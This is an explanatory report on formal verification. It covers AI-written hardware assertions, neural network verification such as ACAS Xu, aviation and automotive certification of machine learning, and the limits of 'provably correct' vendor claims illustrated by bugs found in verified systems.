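Suppose the engineer also asserts that every request from the first client is granted in the next cycle, written `r1 |=> g1`. This is false because the arbiter doesn't grant requests made out of turn.

The engineer then adds an assumption meant to rule out requests during reset, but gets the reset signal backwards and allows requests only during reset. The tool no longer considers any normal operation in which a client makes a request, so it reports the false assertion as proven. This is a vacuous pass, like the Lean proof that every prime equal to 4 is odd.

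Tools can detect this mistake. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) describes how Jasper also checks whether each assertion's triggering condition can occur. Here the condition is a request, and no request can occur, so Jasper identifies the proof as vacuous.

A less drastic assumption can pass this check. If the engineer assumes that clients make requests only on their turn, requests still occur and the assertion holds. The proof is then useful only if the clients' circuits follow that rule, which the engineer can establish by proving the assumption as an assertion about those circuits.

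### AI-written assertions

Engineers write assertions by translating specifications, which are spread over text, tables and timing diagrams, into exact signals and clock cycles. Language models can produce a first draft. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu et al., 2024), a benchmark from NVIDIA, tested this on 79 assertions that experts wrote for common circuits. Models received an English description of each assertion, and Jasper checked whether their version was logically equivalent to the expert's. The best model, GPT-4o, matched 36 of the 79. Another ten were partly right, meaning that one version implied the other.

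A partly right assertion can be useless. One expert assertion required that after data enters a queue, the queue eventually releases data. GPT-4o's version left out the keyword `strong`. Without it, "eventually" counts as satisfied for as long as the event could still happen, so the assertion can't fail even if the queue never releases anything. It counted as partly right because the expert's version implies it, but any assertion implies a statement that is always true.

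Scores on the same 79 tasks have since risen. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, report 71.8% for GPT-5 and 78.8% for a small model they trained for the purpose. They also report 64.1% for GPT-4o, well above its original 45.6%, so different test conditions probably explain part of the rise. The tasks are a weak test of timing, since 62 of the 79 expert assertions describe a single moment.

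*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how many bugs a model's own choice of assertions would catch, which agreement with an expert's assertion doesn't show. Six models from 2025 wrote assertions for 83 open-source designs, using each design's specification without seeing its code. The researchers kept the assertions that Jasper could prove for the correct design, then tried them on 20 copies with one planted bug each.

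GPT-5.2 wrote about 30 valid assertions per design, and 22 of them held for the correct version, but they caught only 10% of the bugs. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 12%. With the assertions from three runs combined, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score, 18.5%. Many of the proven assertions evidently covered behavior that the bugs didn't affect.

In a real project, engineers would also have to spend time on the eight or so GPT-5.2 assertions per design that Jasper didn't prove. Wu and colleagues had a correct design to test them against, but an engineer normally doesn't and has to work out whether each assertion or the design is wrong.

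Showing the model the code helps it pick the right signals, but it may then copy the code's mistakes into the assertions, a risk Zheng and colleagues also warn about. When Wu and colleagues supplied faulty code along with the specification, the model caught more bugs in some designs but far fewer in some of the larger ones. Assertions written from the specification alone are a more independent check.

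Newer models would probably do better, but a related test suggests that the problem persists. In *DVBench* (2026), AI agents build complete simulation environments, including the code that decides whether the chip's behavior is correct. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, wrote code that compiled for all 95 tasks, and that code accepted the correct design in 90 of them. Only 20 environments met all the requirements, which include thresholds for how much of the design the tests exercise.

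### Helper assertions and failed proofs

AI is safer to use for helper assertions because the tool must prove a helper before relying on it, as with annotations in SPARK. A bad helper therefore can't make a false assertion pass.

The strongest evidence comes from researchers at NVIDIA and UCLA. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (Ding, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called AFRA. People supply the design and the target assertions, a language model proposes helper assertions, and Jasper checks everything.

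Earlier systems, such as *CIll* (2026), return each failed induction step to a language model, which revises its helpers. On large designs, these failures can give the model too much detail. The arbiter illustrates how AFRA finds the important failures. An engineer could try to avoid writing a helper by having the tool assume that the grants were correct for several consecutive cycles instead of one. That rules out some unreachable states, but not the one with both turn bits on. As long as no client makes a request, the arbiter can stay in that state for any number of cycles and then fail.

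Ding and colleagues call this a spurious loop. Adding more cycles cannot remove it, so a helper is needed. AFRA searches for short loops and shows them to the model before the other failures. It also lets the model add registers that record history, such as how many packets are in transit, so that helpers can refer to that history. AFRA rejects any added code that would affect the design.

The test used 587 hard target assertions, 343 of them from industrial processor designs. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, AFRA proved an average of 80.5% of the targets per design family, across 13 families. The same model in Codex, without AFRA's methods, averaged 36.4%. AFRA proved about 64% of all 587 targets, which is lower than its average because it proved only 54% of the largest family. The difference between AFRA and Codex is greatest on the industrial designs, where AFRA proved about 197 of the 343 targets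 and Codex proved seven.

Jasper typically checked the industrial proofs in minutes with the helpers AFRA had found, but had no full proof after 12 hours without them. AFRA took about an hour on the tasks it solved, and one CPU design needed 994 helpers. Reusing the helpers could save engineers time again when they recheck a design after a change, although a large change may require new ones.

Ding and colleagues don't claim that AFRA can approve a design for manufacture, since somebody still has to write a complete set of target assertions. The industrial designs are anonymous, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the test.

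Zheng and colleagues describe AI systems that choose a proof strategy, for instance by splitting a design into modules and proving properties of each, or by tuning the solver's search. Older automation already does some of this. Jasper, for example, can select its own proof engines.

Other systems explain failures. A counterexample may involve hundreds of signals over many cycles, and the cause can lie far from the visible error. FVDebug turns the counterexample into a graph showing which signals affected which. A language model then looks for evidence for and against each possible cause and proposes a repair. The first repair it proposed worked in 71% of 38 test cases. Engineers can test a repair by running the proof again, but they can't test the explanation that way.

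### Agents from the established vendors

The tool vendors now sell AI agents of their own. Cadence bought the startup ChipStack in 2025 and uses its name for an agent that writes design and verification code. In September 2026, Synopsys announced Autopilot, a set of seven specialized agents that customers can combine with their own models and data. Synopsys planned to make Autopilot generally available by the end of the year, according to Downing (2026) in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.

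Siemens also offers agents. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, notes that the three vendors mean different things by "autonomous", but that their agents "all answer to older tools". A customer can therefore trust a formal proof as much as before, but still has to check that the agent chose the right assertions and assumptions.

### Aristotle for Verilog

Harmonic's Aristotle system instead translates Verilog into Lean and searches for a proof there. It also verifies C code. Customers can run it on their own servers, which matters to companies that guard their designs. Harmonic charges by use, with "no seats or licenses" according to its *Aristotle* product page, so a small team can try formal verification without committing to a fixed-term license.

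Lean may help with behavior that takes many cycles to develop. A bounded check has to include a copy of the circuit's logic for every cycle, whereas a Lean proof can treat a counter as a number and reason about all its values together. But a person or program has to find that proof, and Ding and colleagues note that Lean-based methods can express any RTL code but give an agent little indication of its progress. They didn't test a Lean-based method, so their results don't show how Aristotle would compare with AFRA or Jasper.

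Harmonic's main example for chips is Tensordyne, which makes hardware for running AI models. Schilling's *Tensordyne Napier* presents the company as a challenger to NVIDIA and Google. Harmonic advertises that Aristotle found bugs "110,000 cycles deep" in Tensordyne's hardest block. A chip running at one gigahertz completes that many cycles in about a tenth of a millisecond, so a bug far too deep for an ordinary bounded check to reach could appear almost immediately in use. Simulation can easily run for that many cycles, but it checks only the inputs somebody tries.

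The product page advertises that Aristotle found bugs, but not that it proved the block correct. It also doesn't name the properties that Aristotle proved or refuted, or the specification they came from. Jonathan Ko, a verification engineer at Tensordyne, says that Aristotle also compares the company's written specifications with its RTL and flags ambiguities. That could help with the main weakness of AI-written assertions if people resolve the ambiguities.

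Ko also calls the tool "nearly fire-and-forget" and says it handles cases "unthinkable with traditional tools". These accounts come from the vendor and its customer, and there is no published comparison with traditional tools on the same block. The bugs are easier to confirm, because Tensordyne's engineers can replay Aristotle's counterexamples on the design.

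## Can a neural network be certified for aircraft or cars?

A neural network consists of numbers called weights, sometimes billions of them, which a training program adjusted until the network's outputs fitted a set of examples. Engineers therefore cannot compare it with a specification line by line, as they can with a program or a chip design. Proving anything about a network is hard, and specifying the property to prove is often harder.

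Certification is a decision by a regulator or an independent assessor that a product is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator considers the training data, the operating conditions, the development process, the tests and the plans for monitoring. A formal proof covers one stated property and is at most one part of this evidence, so a verified network can still be refused certification. A regulator can also certify a system without a formal proof about its network.

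### Bounds for a very small network

Verification tools most often try to prove local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, if it classifies every input within a small distance ε of x the same way as x. Distance usually means the largest change to any single number, so the property covers every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.

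The definition doesn't mention the correct answer. A network that labels every picture "empty road" is locally robust everywhere.

The tool can't try every input near x, so it calculates bounds on the output instead. Many networks combine weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a tiny example with two ReLUs:

y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

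At x = 1, the output y is 2. Suppose the network classifies an input as "safe" whenever y is above 1.75. Local robustness at x = 1 with ε = 0.1 then means that y stays above 1.75 for every x from 0.9 to 1.1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the lowest and highest value of each part separately:

| Part | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2·ReLU(x) | 1.8 | 2.2 |
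| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0.1 |
| y | 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7 | 2.2 − 0 = 2.2 |

Since 1.7 is below 1.75, the method can't prove the property, even though it is true. Up to x = 1, the second ReLU is 0, so y = 2x, which rises from 1.8 to 2. Above x = 1, y = 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1, which rises from 2 to 2.1. The true range is therefore 1.8 to 2.1. Interval arithmetic got 1.7 by combining the lowest value of the first part, at x = 0.9, with the highest value of the second, at x = 1.1, although x can't be both at once.

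One remedy is to split the problem at x = 1 and calculate the intervals again. The lower half gives 1.8 to 2 and the upper half 1.9 to 2.2, so y is above 1.75 in both. This method, called branch and bound, always works for networks like this one given enough time, but each ReLU can double the number of cases.

Another remedy is to replace a ReLU with a straight line that it never exceeds. Between 0.9 and 1.1, ReLU(x − 1) is at most (x − 0.9)/2. So y is at least 2x − (x − 0.9)/2 = 1.5x + 0.45, which is never less than 1.8 in that range. This proves the property without splitting. Modern tools combine both methods, but a property may still be true when they fail to prove it.

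### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. Researchers compressed the table into 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

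In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested a new solver on these networks. Splitting on all 300 ReLUs could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex instead lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistency, and splits only if the repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

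They tested ten properties, with mixed results:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested, in about 11 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks; the solver ran out of time on four |
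| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | False for 35 of 36 networks |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network repeats it or reports "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

One of the two failures occurred because the specification was too strict. The networks strongly favor repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and people later judged this acceptable. The other failure was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

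Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary inputs to one network. At one input, the network was robust within a distance of 0.025 but not 0.05. A customer can't assume that a result at one input carries over to others. The solver used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and its safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee that every proof is correct.

All of these properties concern a single run of a network, but avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions while both aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the whole sequence. They assumed favorable conditions, including perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight and a drone that follows each instruction at once. They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet horizontally,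 to find starting positions that lead to them.

The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Those angles describe the same direction but are very different inputs to a network.

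Bak and Tran proved the system safe after limiting the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof applies to a version that rounds its inputs to a grid, which leaves finitely many inputs to check. For comparison, they also ran random simulations. When the aircraft were converging vertically, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 0.07 near-collisions on average, so most batches of that size would have missed the danger.

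These failures show that an aircraft can be unsafe even after engineers have proved several sensible properties of its neural network. The networks were an early prototype, so later versions of ACAS Xu could still be safe.

### What current tools can prove

ACAS Xu is still a benchmark in the annual competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem despite years of effort. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on a graphics processor. It uses straight lines to calculate bounds on a network's output, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. It also handles transformers, the type of network behind language models.

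The difficulty of verifying a network depends partly on its number of weights and partly on the range of inputs the property covers. A tool may quickly prove a property of a large image classifier if it allows only tiny changes to one picture, yet fail on a small controller if the property covers a wide range of situations. Reluplex ran out of time on one ACAS Xu property partly because the input range was large.

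Competition entrants get 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one, but rounding can make it unclear which answer is correct. Suppose a property requires the output to be more than 1.75, and the lowest possible output in exact arithmetic is 1.75000001. The property holds, but it appears to fail if a computer rounds the output to 1.75. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance for such cases, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct.

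In 2026 the organizers required inputs to satisfy the specification exactly, and they ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results repeatable but does not establish the right answer on other machines.

Engineers can also buy this kind of analysis. The French research organization CEA licenses PyRAT, a closed-source tool that came third in the competition. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, offers robustness checks in an add-on to its deep-learning software. The add-on labels each input "verified", "violated" or "unproven". Interval arithmetic would have left the tiny network above "unproven".

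### Why nobody can write "no pedestrian is missed"

To prove that its camera network never misses a pedestrian, a carmaker would need a mathematical definition of which images contain one. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can translate "the intruder is directly ahead" into a range of distances and angles. A camera image is a grid of perhaps a few million brightness values, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the grids that show a pedestrian. Such a formula could replace the network as the detector.

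Engineers can collect 10,000 labeled photographs of pedestrians and try to prove that the network is locally robust around each one. But the next pedestrian will appear in a picture that isn't close to any of them. Even shifting a photograph sideways by a single pixel can change the values along the edge of a black coat against a white wall from nearly 0 to nearly 255, far more than the ε in a typical robustness proof.

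A larger ε causes the opposite problem. Suppose a pedestrian at night is only three brightness levels lighter than the background. With ε = 3, the pictures near the photograph include one of the empty road. Local robustness would then require the network to report a pedestrian who isn't there.

A third approach describes each scene with a few numbers, such as the pedestrian's position, height and clothing color, and uses a graphics program to turn them into an image. The specification can then cover a range of positions and heights. However, the graphics program becomes part of the trusted base, and the proof provides little evidence of how the network will behave on real streets if the program's images don't resemble them.

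### What a regulator looks at

Regulators have long certified software without a proof that it is correct. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, current aviation standards assume that engineers write down the required behavior, trace each part of the code to a requirement, and test it. Nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement. Engineers also normally measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but one input can exercise an entire network, so full coverage doesn't show that the network has been tested thoroughly.

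Testing alone can't show that the most dangerous functions are reliable enough. Regulators generally expect manufacturers of large aircraft to keep the rate of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence through testing, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

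The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must show that the data represent the intended conditions, that the network performs well on separate data, and that converting it for the aircraft's computer hasn't made its performance worse. They must also give statistical limits on how much worse the network might do on new inputs.

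In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators could ask an applicant what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, whether the role expected of the pilot is realistic, and how the operator will notice if performance declines. A robustness proof could help show that the network tolerates small disturbances, but it can't show that the training data included enough examples of conditions such as snow. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal methods as accepted evidence.

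Certification can also accept errors that a formal property would forbid. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes their approach as based on performance thresholds and acceptable error. A traffic detector that misses one aircraft in a thousand would fail the property "never misses an aircraft", but it might still be acceptable as an aid to a pilot who is also looking out of the window.

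### The rules in late 2026

Most of the rules for aviation are still drafts. The two ISO documents for cars are finished, but one is a specification, which is less mature than a full standard.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance on AI that assists people or works with them | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Adds advanced automation and further AI techniques | Draft from June 2026; comments closed in August |
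| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still pending in September |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | How to develop aviation systems that contain machine learning | Draft; publication planned for December 31, 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | Road-vehicle hazards that arise without any malfunction | Standard, published in 2022 |
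| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Specification, published in December 2024 |

EASA's concept papers are guidance, but the proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, would turn the general principles into formal requirements. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a second proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation. The newest concept paper goes further than the proposed rules. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

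The draft industry standard for aviation, ED-324, has narrower limits. Aviation engineers grade components from A to E by the worst effect a failure could have. A failure can be catastrophic at level A and has minor effects at level D. As of August 2025, the draft allowed machine learning only up to level C. It also required supervised learning, which uses labeled examples, and allowed no further learning once the system is in use.

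The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for working group WG-114 now lists 31 December 2026 as the target, with supporting documents to follow in mid-2027.

EASA writes general guidance first, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works with individual applicants and settles new questions in documents called issue papers. The FAA's approach lets a company start before the standards are ready, but an agreement about one simple product may not help much with a more complicated one.

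### Daedalean's landing and traffic systems

Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016, did more than most firms to prepare for the use of neural networks in the cockpit. It developed camera systems that help pilots find the runway and notice other aircraft. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes two joint studies with EASA, the first on landing guidance and the second on traffic detection. AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021) reports that both studies contributed to EASA's proposed guidance for AI that assists people.

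Daedalean also worked on landing guidance with the FAA, which published a 140-page report in 2022. According to Daedalean's own timeline, in April of that year the FAA released an issue paper and EASA released a similar document, a certification review item. The next step on the timeline was certifying a specific product. Warwick wrote in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the traffic detector might be certified by early 2025.

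AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported in August that Destinus, a European drone maker, had agreed to buy Daedalean and would give priority to advanced uncrewed aircraft. Destinus (2026) announced in January that it had completed the purchase for 180 million Swiss francs, about $225 million. It plans to use the technology in interceptors, cruise missiles and drones, and it put Daedalean's former chief executive in charge of military programs. It also plans to continue work for civil aviation.

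The announcement calls Daedalean's technology "certified", but it names no product, regulator or date. Daedalean's work clearly influenced EASA's guidance, but that is different from getting a product certified. The sale price suggests Daedalean's engineering was valuable, though perhaps more to a weapons maker than to the owners of small aircraft.

### Which learned functions have approval?

The best-documented case in aviation is a small neural network, much simpler than a camera system, that Collins Aerospace built to recommend a cruising altitude. It replaces an algorithm that needed more computing power. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how Collins can show compliance.

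That is an agreement about what evidence would be enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, don't report a final approval of the product. Collins also had an advantage over Daedalean, because the older algorithm presumably gives a reference answer for any input. Engineers can therefore measure the network's errors directly, as they could with the ACAS Xu table. Daedalean had no such reference, since no algorithm supplies the right answer for every view from a cockpit window.

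In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named runway-overrun alerts as the likely first use, followed by traffic detection. But EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work lists guidance, proposed rules and research, and no approved product. Ryan's report from the same month describes demonstrations, including a cockpit assistant that leaves all decisions to the pilot.

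EASA's initial policy excludes machine learning from components at levels A and B, as does the draft of ED-324. A network that could cause a catastrophe by itself therefore has no standard route to approval in a European airliner. The draft does cover level C, but even with a published standard, each applicant would still have to make its own case.

Standards for cars have gone further, with a different kind of approval. The main older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers errors that happen even when the system works as designed, such as a camera network mistaking a white truck for the sky. Under this standard, manufacturers look for situations that trigger such errors, reduce the risk, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations nobody has thought of. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on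 data, training and the safety argument for AI. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 requires a formal proof about the network to establish safety.

Following these documents doesn't by itself give a carmaker permission to sell a car. In December 2021 Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. The system could drive in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h while the driver looked away. The authority approved the whole system, including its sensors, brakes and procedure for returning control to the driver, and didn't grade the perception software separately.

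In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely on learned perception, carry passengers in California under state permits. Learned functions are therefore already used for more safety-critical tasks on the road than aviation regulators allow in the air, and the evidence for their safety comes from road data, tests and audits.

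## What do "provably correct" and "hallucination-free" certify?

A regulator examines a whole system before approving it, but a buyer of a verification product often starts with only the vendor's description, which tends to cover more than the vendor has proved.

AWS promised "provable assurance" when it launched its answer checker on August 6, 2025, and used the phrase again in June 2026. The Decoder reports that Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, said in July 2025 that in quantitative subjects "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations". By October 2026, the headline on Harmonic's *Aristotle* product page was "Code, proven correct". Axiom was calling its approach "verified AI" by March 2026, and SiliconANGLE wrote that it can give "mathematical certainty" that an AI-generated function always returns the correct answer. Imandra's "error-free" comes from the World Federation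 of Exchanges profile, published on August 3, 2026.

### The four claims in one form

A proof supports statements of the form "model M has property S under assumptions A, as checked by tool T". The table gives the strongest such statement for each claim.

| Claim | Property S | Model M | Assumptions A | Tool T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: "provable assurance" | The answer's conclusion follows from its premises and the policy rules | Rules that a language model extracted from the customer's document | The rules match the document, the translation matches the answer, and the premises are true | An SMT solver |
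| Harmonic: "Code, proven correct" | One stated property, such as "the response is never longer than the request" | The Lean translation of the customer's code | The translation is right, the theorem means what the user intended, and the listed conditions hold | Lean's kernel |
| Axiom: "verified AI" | One theorem | The mathematical objects or program defined in Lean | The definitions mean what the reader thinks they mean | Lean's kernel |
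| Imandra: "error-free" | One verification goal, such as a consistent ranking of orders | A formal model of the trading venue | The exchange's live code behaves like the model | The ImandraX engine |

These narrower statements are still valuable. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *Position* that accuracy describes a large set of outputs, whereas a certificate applies to one output. Their example is SATNet, a neural network that solves 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles like those it trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer clues. A short program can check any completed grid, however the network found it.

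Another system in the survey, NeurASP, uses a network to read the digits from images and a logic solver to fill in the grid. Every grid it produces obeys the rules and matches the digits the network read. But if the network reads a 3 as an 8, the solver may return a valid solution to the wrong puzzle.

Amazon's checker has the same weakness, because its translation step is also probabilistic. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* reproduces an AWS post from April 2026 that promises a "provably correct, auditable assessment". The post criticizes using one language model to judge another, because "one probabilistic system validating another" cannot give a formal guarantee.

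Harmonic's product page makes a similar leap, saying that "results don't need a confidence score" because a proof covers every input. That is reasonable for assertions in the code, but when AI translates an English description into the theorem, a confidence score for the translation would be useful.

A mathematical result also limits any general promise to eliminate hallucinations. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a language model that can produce any finite text and a program that blocks some of those texts. They prove that the program can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. No algorithm can decide the truth of every statement in arithmetic, so a checker that blocks every false arithmetic statement must also block infinitely many true ones.

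The theorem means that a checker for arithmetic in general can guarantee no false approvals only if it sometimes withholds approval from a true statement. Harmonic's "unresolved" label and Amazon's low recall are two forms of this tradeoff. The theorem doesn't predict how often true statements go unapproved in practice, and exact enforcement remains possible for many narrower policies.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

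The most detailed evidence on how verified software fails comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three distributed research systems with machine-checked proofs. In each system, several servers hold copies of the same data that must stay consistent even when messages get lost or a server crashes. The researchers read the code and specifications, then tested the systems with repeated messages, interrupted disk writes and other faults that occur in real networks and computers.

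They found 16 bugs, and the developers confirmed all the problems they reported:

| System | What it does | Bugs in interface code | Bugs in the specification | Bugs in verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Makes servers agree on the order of operations, using the MultiPaxos protocol | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | Does the same with the Raft protocol | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | Stores data so that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause | 3 | 1 | 0 |
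| Total | | 11 | 2 | 3 |

The interface code connects the proved part of a system to the network, the disk and the users. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs of this kind.

None of the 16 bugs was a mistake in the protocols themselves, although the researchers had looked for such mistakes and the protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users, but the result suggests that the proofs prevented the errors they covered.

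### How a valid proof can mislead

A certified result can mislead a buyer if its specification, model, assumptions about the environment or trusted base is flawed, or if the result isn't relevant to the buyer's needs. The 2017 study gives examples of the first four problems.

IronFleet's specification left out a property that users would expect. If a client asks the servers to add £10 to an account, gets no reply and sends the request again, the servers should add the money only once. IronFleet's code did this, but the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they define the property they proved more narrowly. That is a fair answer from a specialist, but a buyer who saw only the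 word "verified" would not have known to ask whether the proof covered repeated requests.

Specifications that people wrote to test AI can also be faulty. Harmonic advertises a score of 96.8% on VERINA, a code-verification benchmark from researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 formal specifications correct and 23 false, and the score counts both. In the false cases, about one in eight of the total, the program and its specification did not match.

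Verdi's model differs from the running system because its proof treats functions as mathematical objects, which never run out of memory. One function, which a compiler generated from proved code, calls itself for each entry as it builds a list of the requests that a server has missed. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, these calls used up the memory that a real computer reserves for them, and another server crashed. Fonseca and colleagues count the bug as an interface problem because the proof did not cover memory use, but it means that proved code can still crash.

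Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch that Lean had until September 2026 between a function's logical definition, which people use in proofs, and its compiled version, which the computer runs. When a program asked for one byte of a text at an impossibly distant position, the definition returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean's `native_decide` feature lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code, and Trail of Bits used it to prove that the same text was both empty and not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

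Lean's kernel worked as designed. A reader who saw only Lean's check mark would have missed the trick, but the theorem's list of axioms revealed it with an extra entry for the compiled code. Lean's developers removed the mismatch within five days.

Chapar's proof assumes a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. For example, one client might store "no question yet" and then replace it with a question, and a second client might read the question and store a reply. If the network then delivers the "no question yet" message again, it overwrites the question, and a third client sees the reply without the question. Chapar's proof was supposed to rule this out. The developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network meets the stated conditions, which is true but of little use to anyone running Chapar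 over UDP.

IronFleet's trusted base also failed. The package included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The verifier printed a summary with no errors, followed by a message that the prover had died. A build tool read only the summary and reported that every program had passed, including programs that asserted something false.

Fonseca and colleagues found no critical bugs in the part of the verifier that does the reasoning, but such bugs do exist, like the Lean kernel flaw from July 2026. A second checker does not always catch them. According to the Lean Language Reference, Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw, showed how a single malicious proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in the independent checker nanoda.

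### A compression program proved in Lean

A more recent case involves AI on both sides. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression software, and proved properties of it. One of the main theorems is that for any data under one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. (A program that left all data unchanged would satisfy this theorem too, so it matters that other theorems cover the compression method itself.)

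kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test from April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know that the code was verified, and told the agent to look for bugs. In about 19 hours, it ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the application code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

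One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP file headers. Nobody had proved anything about this part, and it used the file size given in the header without checking it. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using 64-bit arithmetic. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and the program could write far past the end of them. A malicious ZIP file could trigger this bug, which affected every version of Lean at the time.

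Customers would probably care most about this kind of memory error, and the theorems about compression did not reveal it. But the test also supports verification, because an unusually thorough search found no errors in the proved code.

### Do the bugs lie outside the proofs?

Defenders of formal verification argue that bugs cluster in the parts nobody has proved. Bhargavan (2026) makes this case in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, drawing on experience with HACL*, a cryptographic library with code in Firefox and Linux. The library consists of 135,000 lines of code generated from a proved original and 1,800 lines of unproved C. In nine years, the developers had to correct a specification twice. Users found bugs in the unproved C more often than that.

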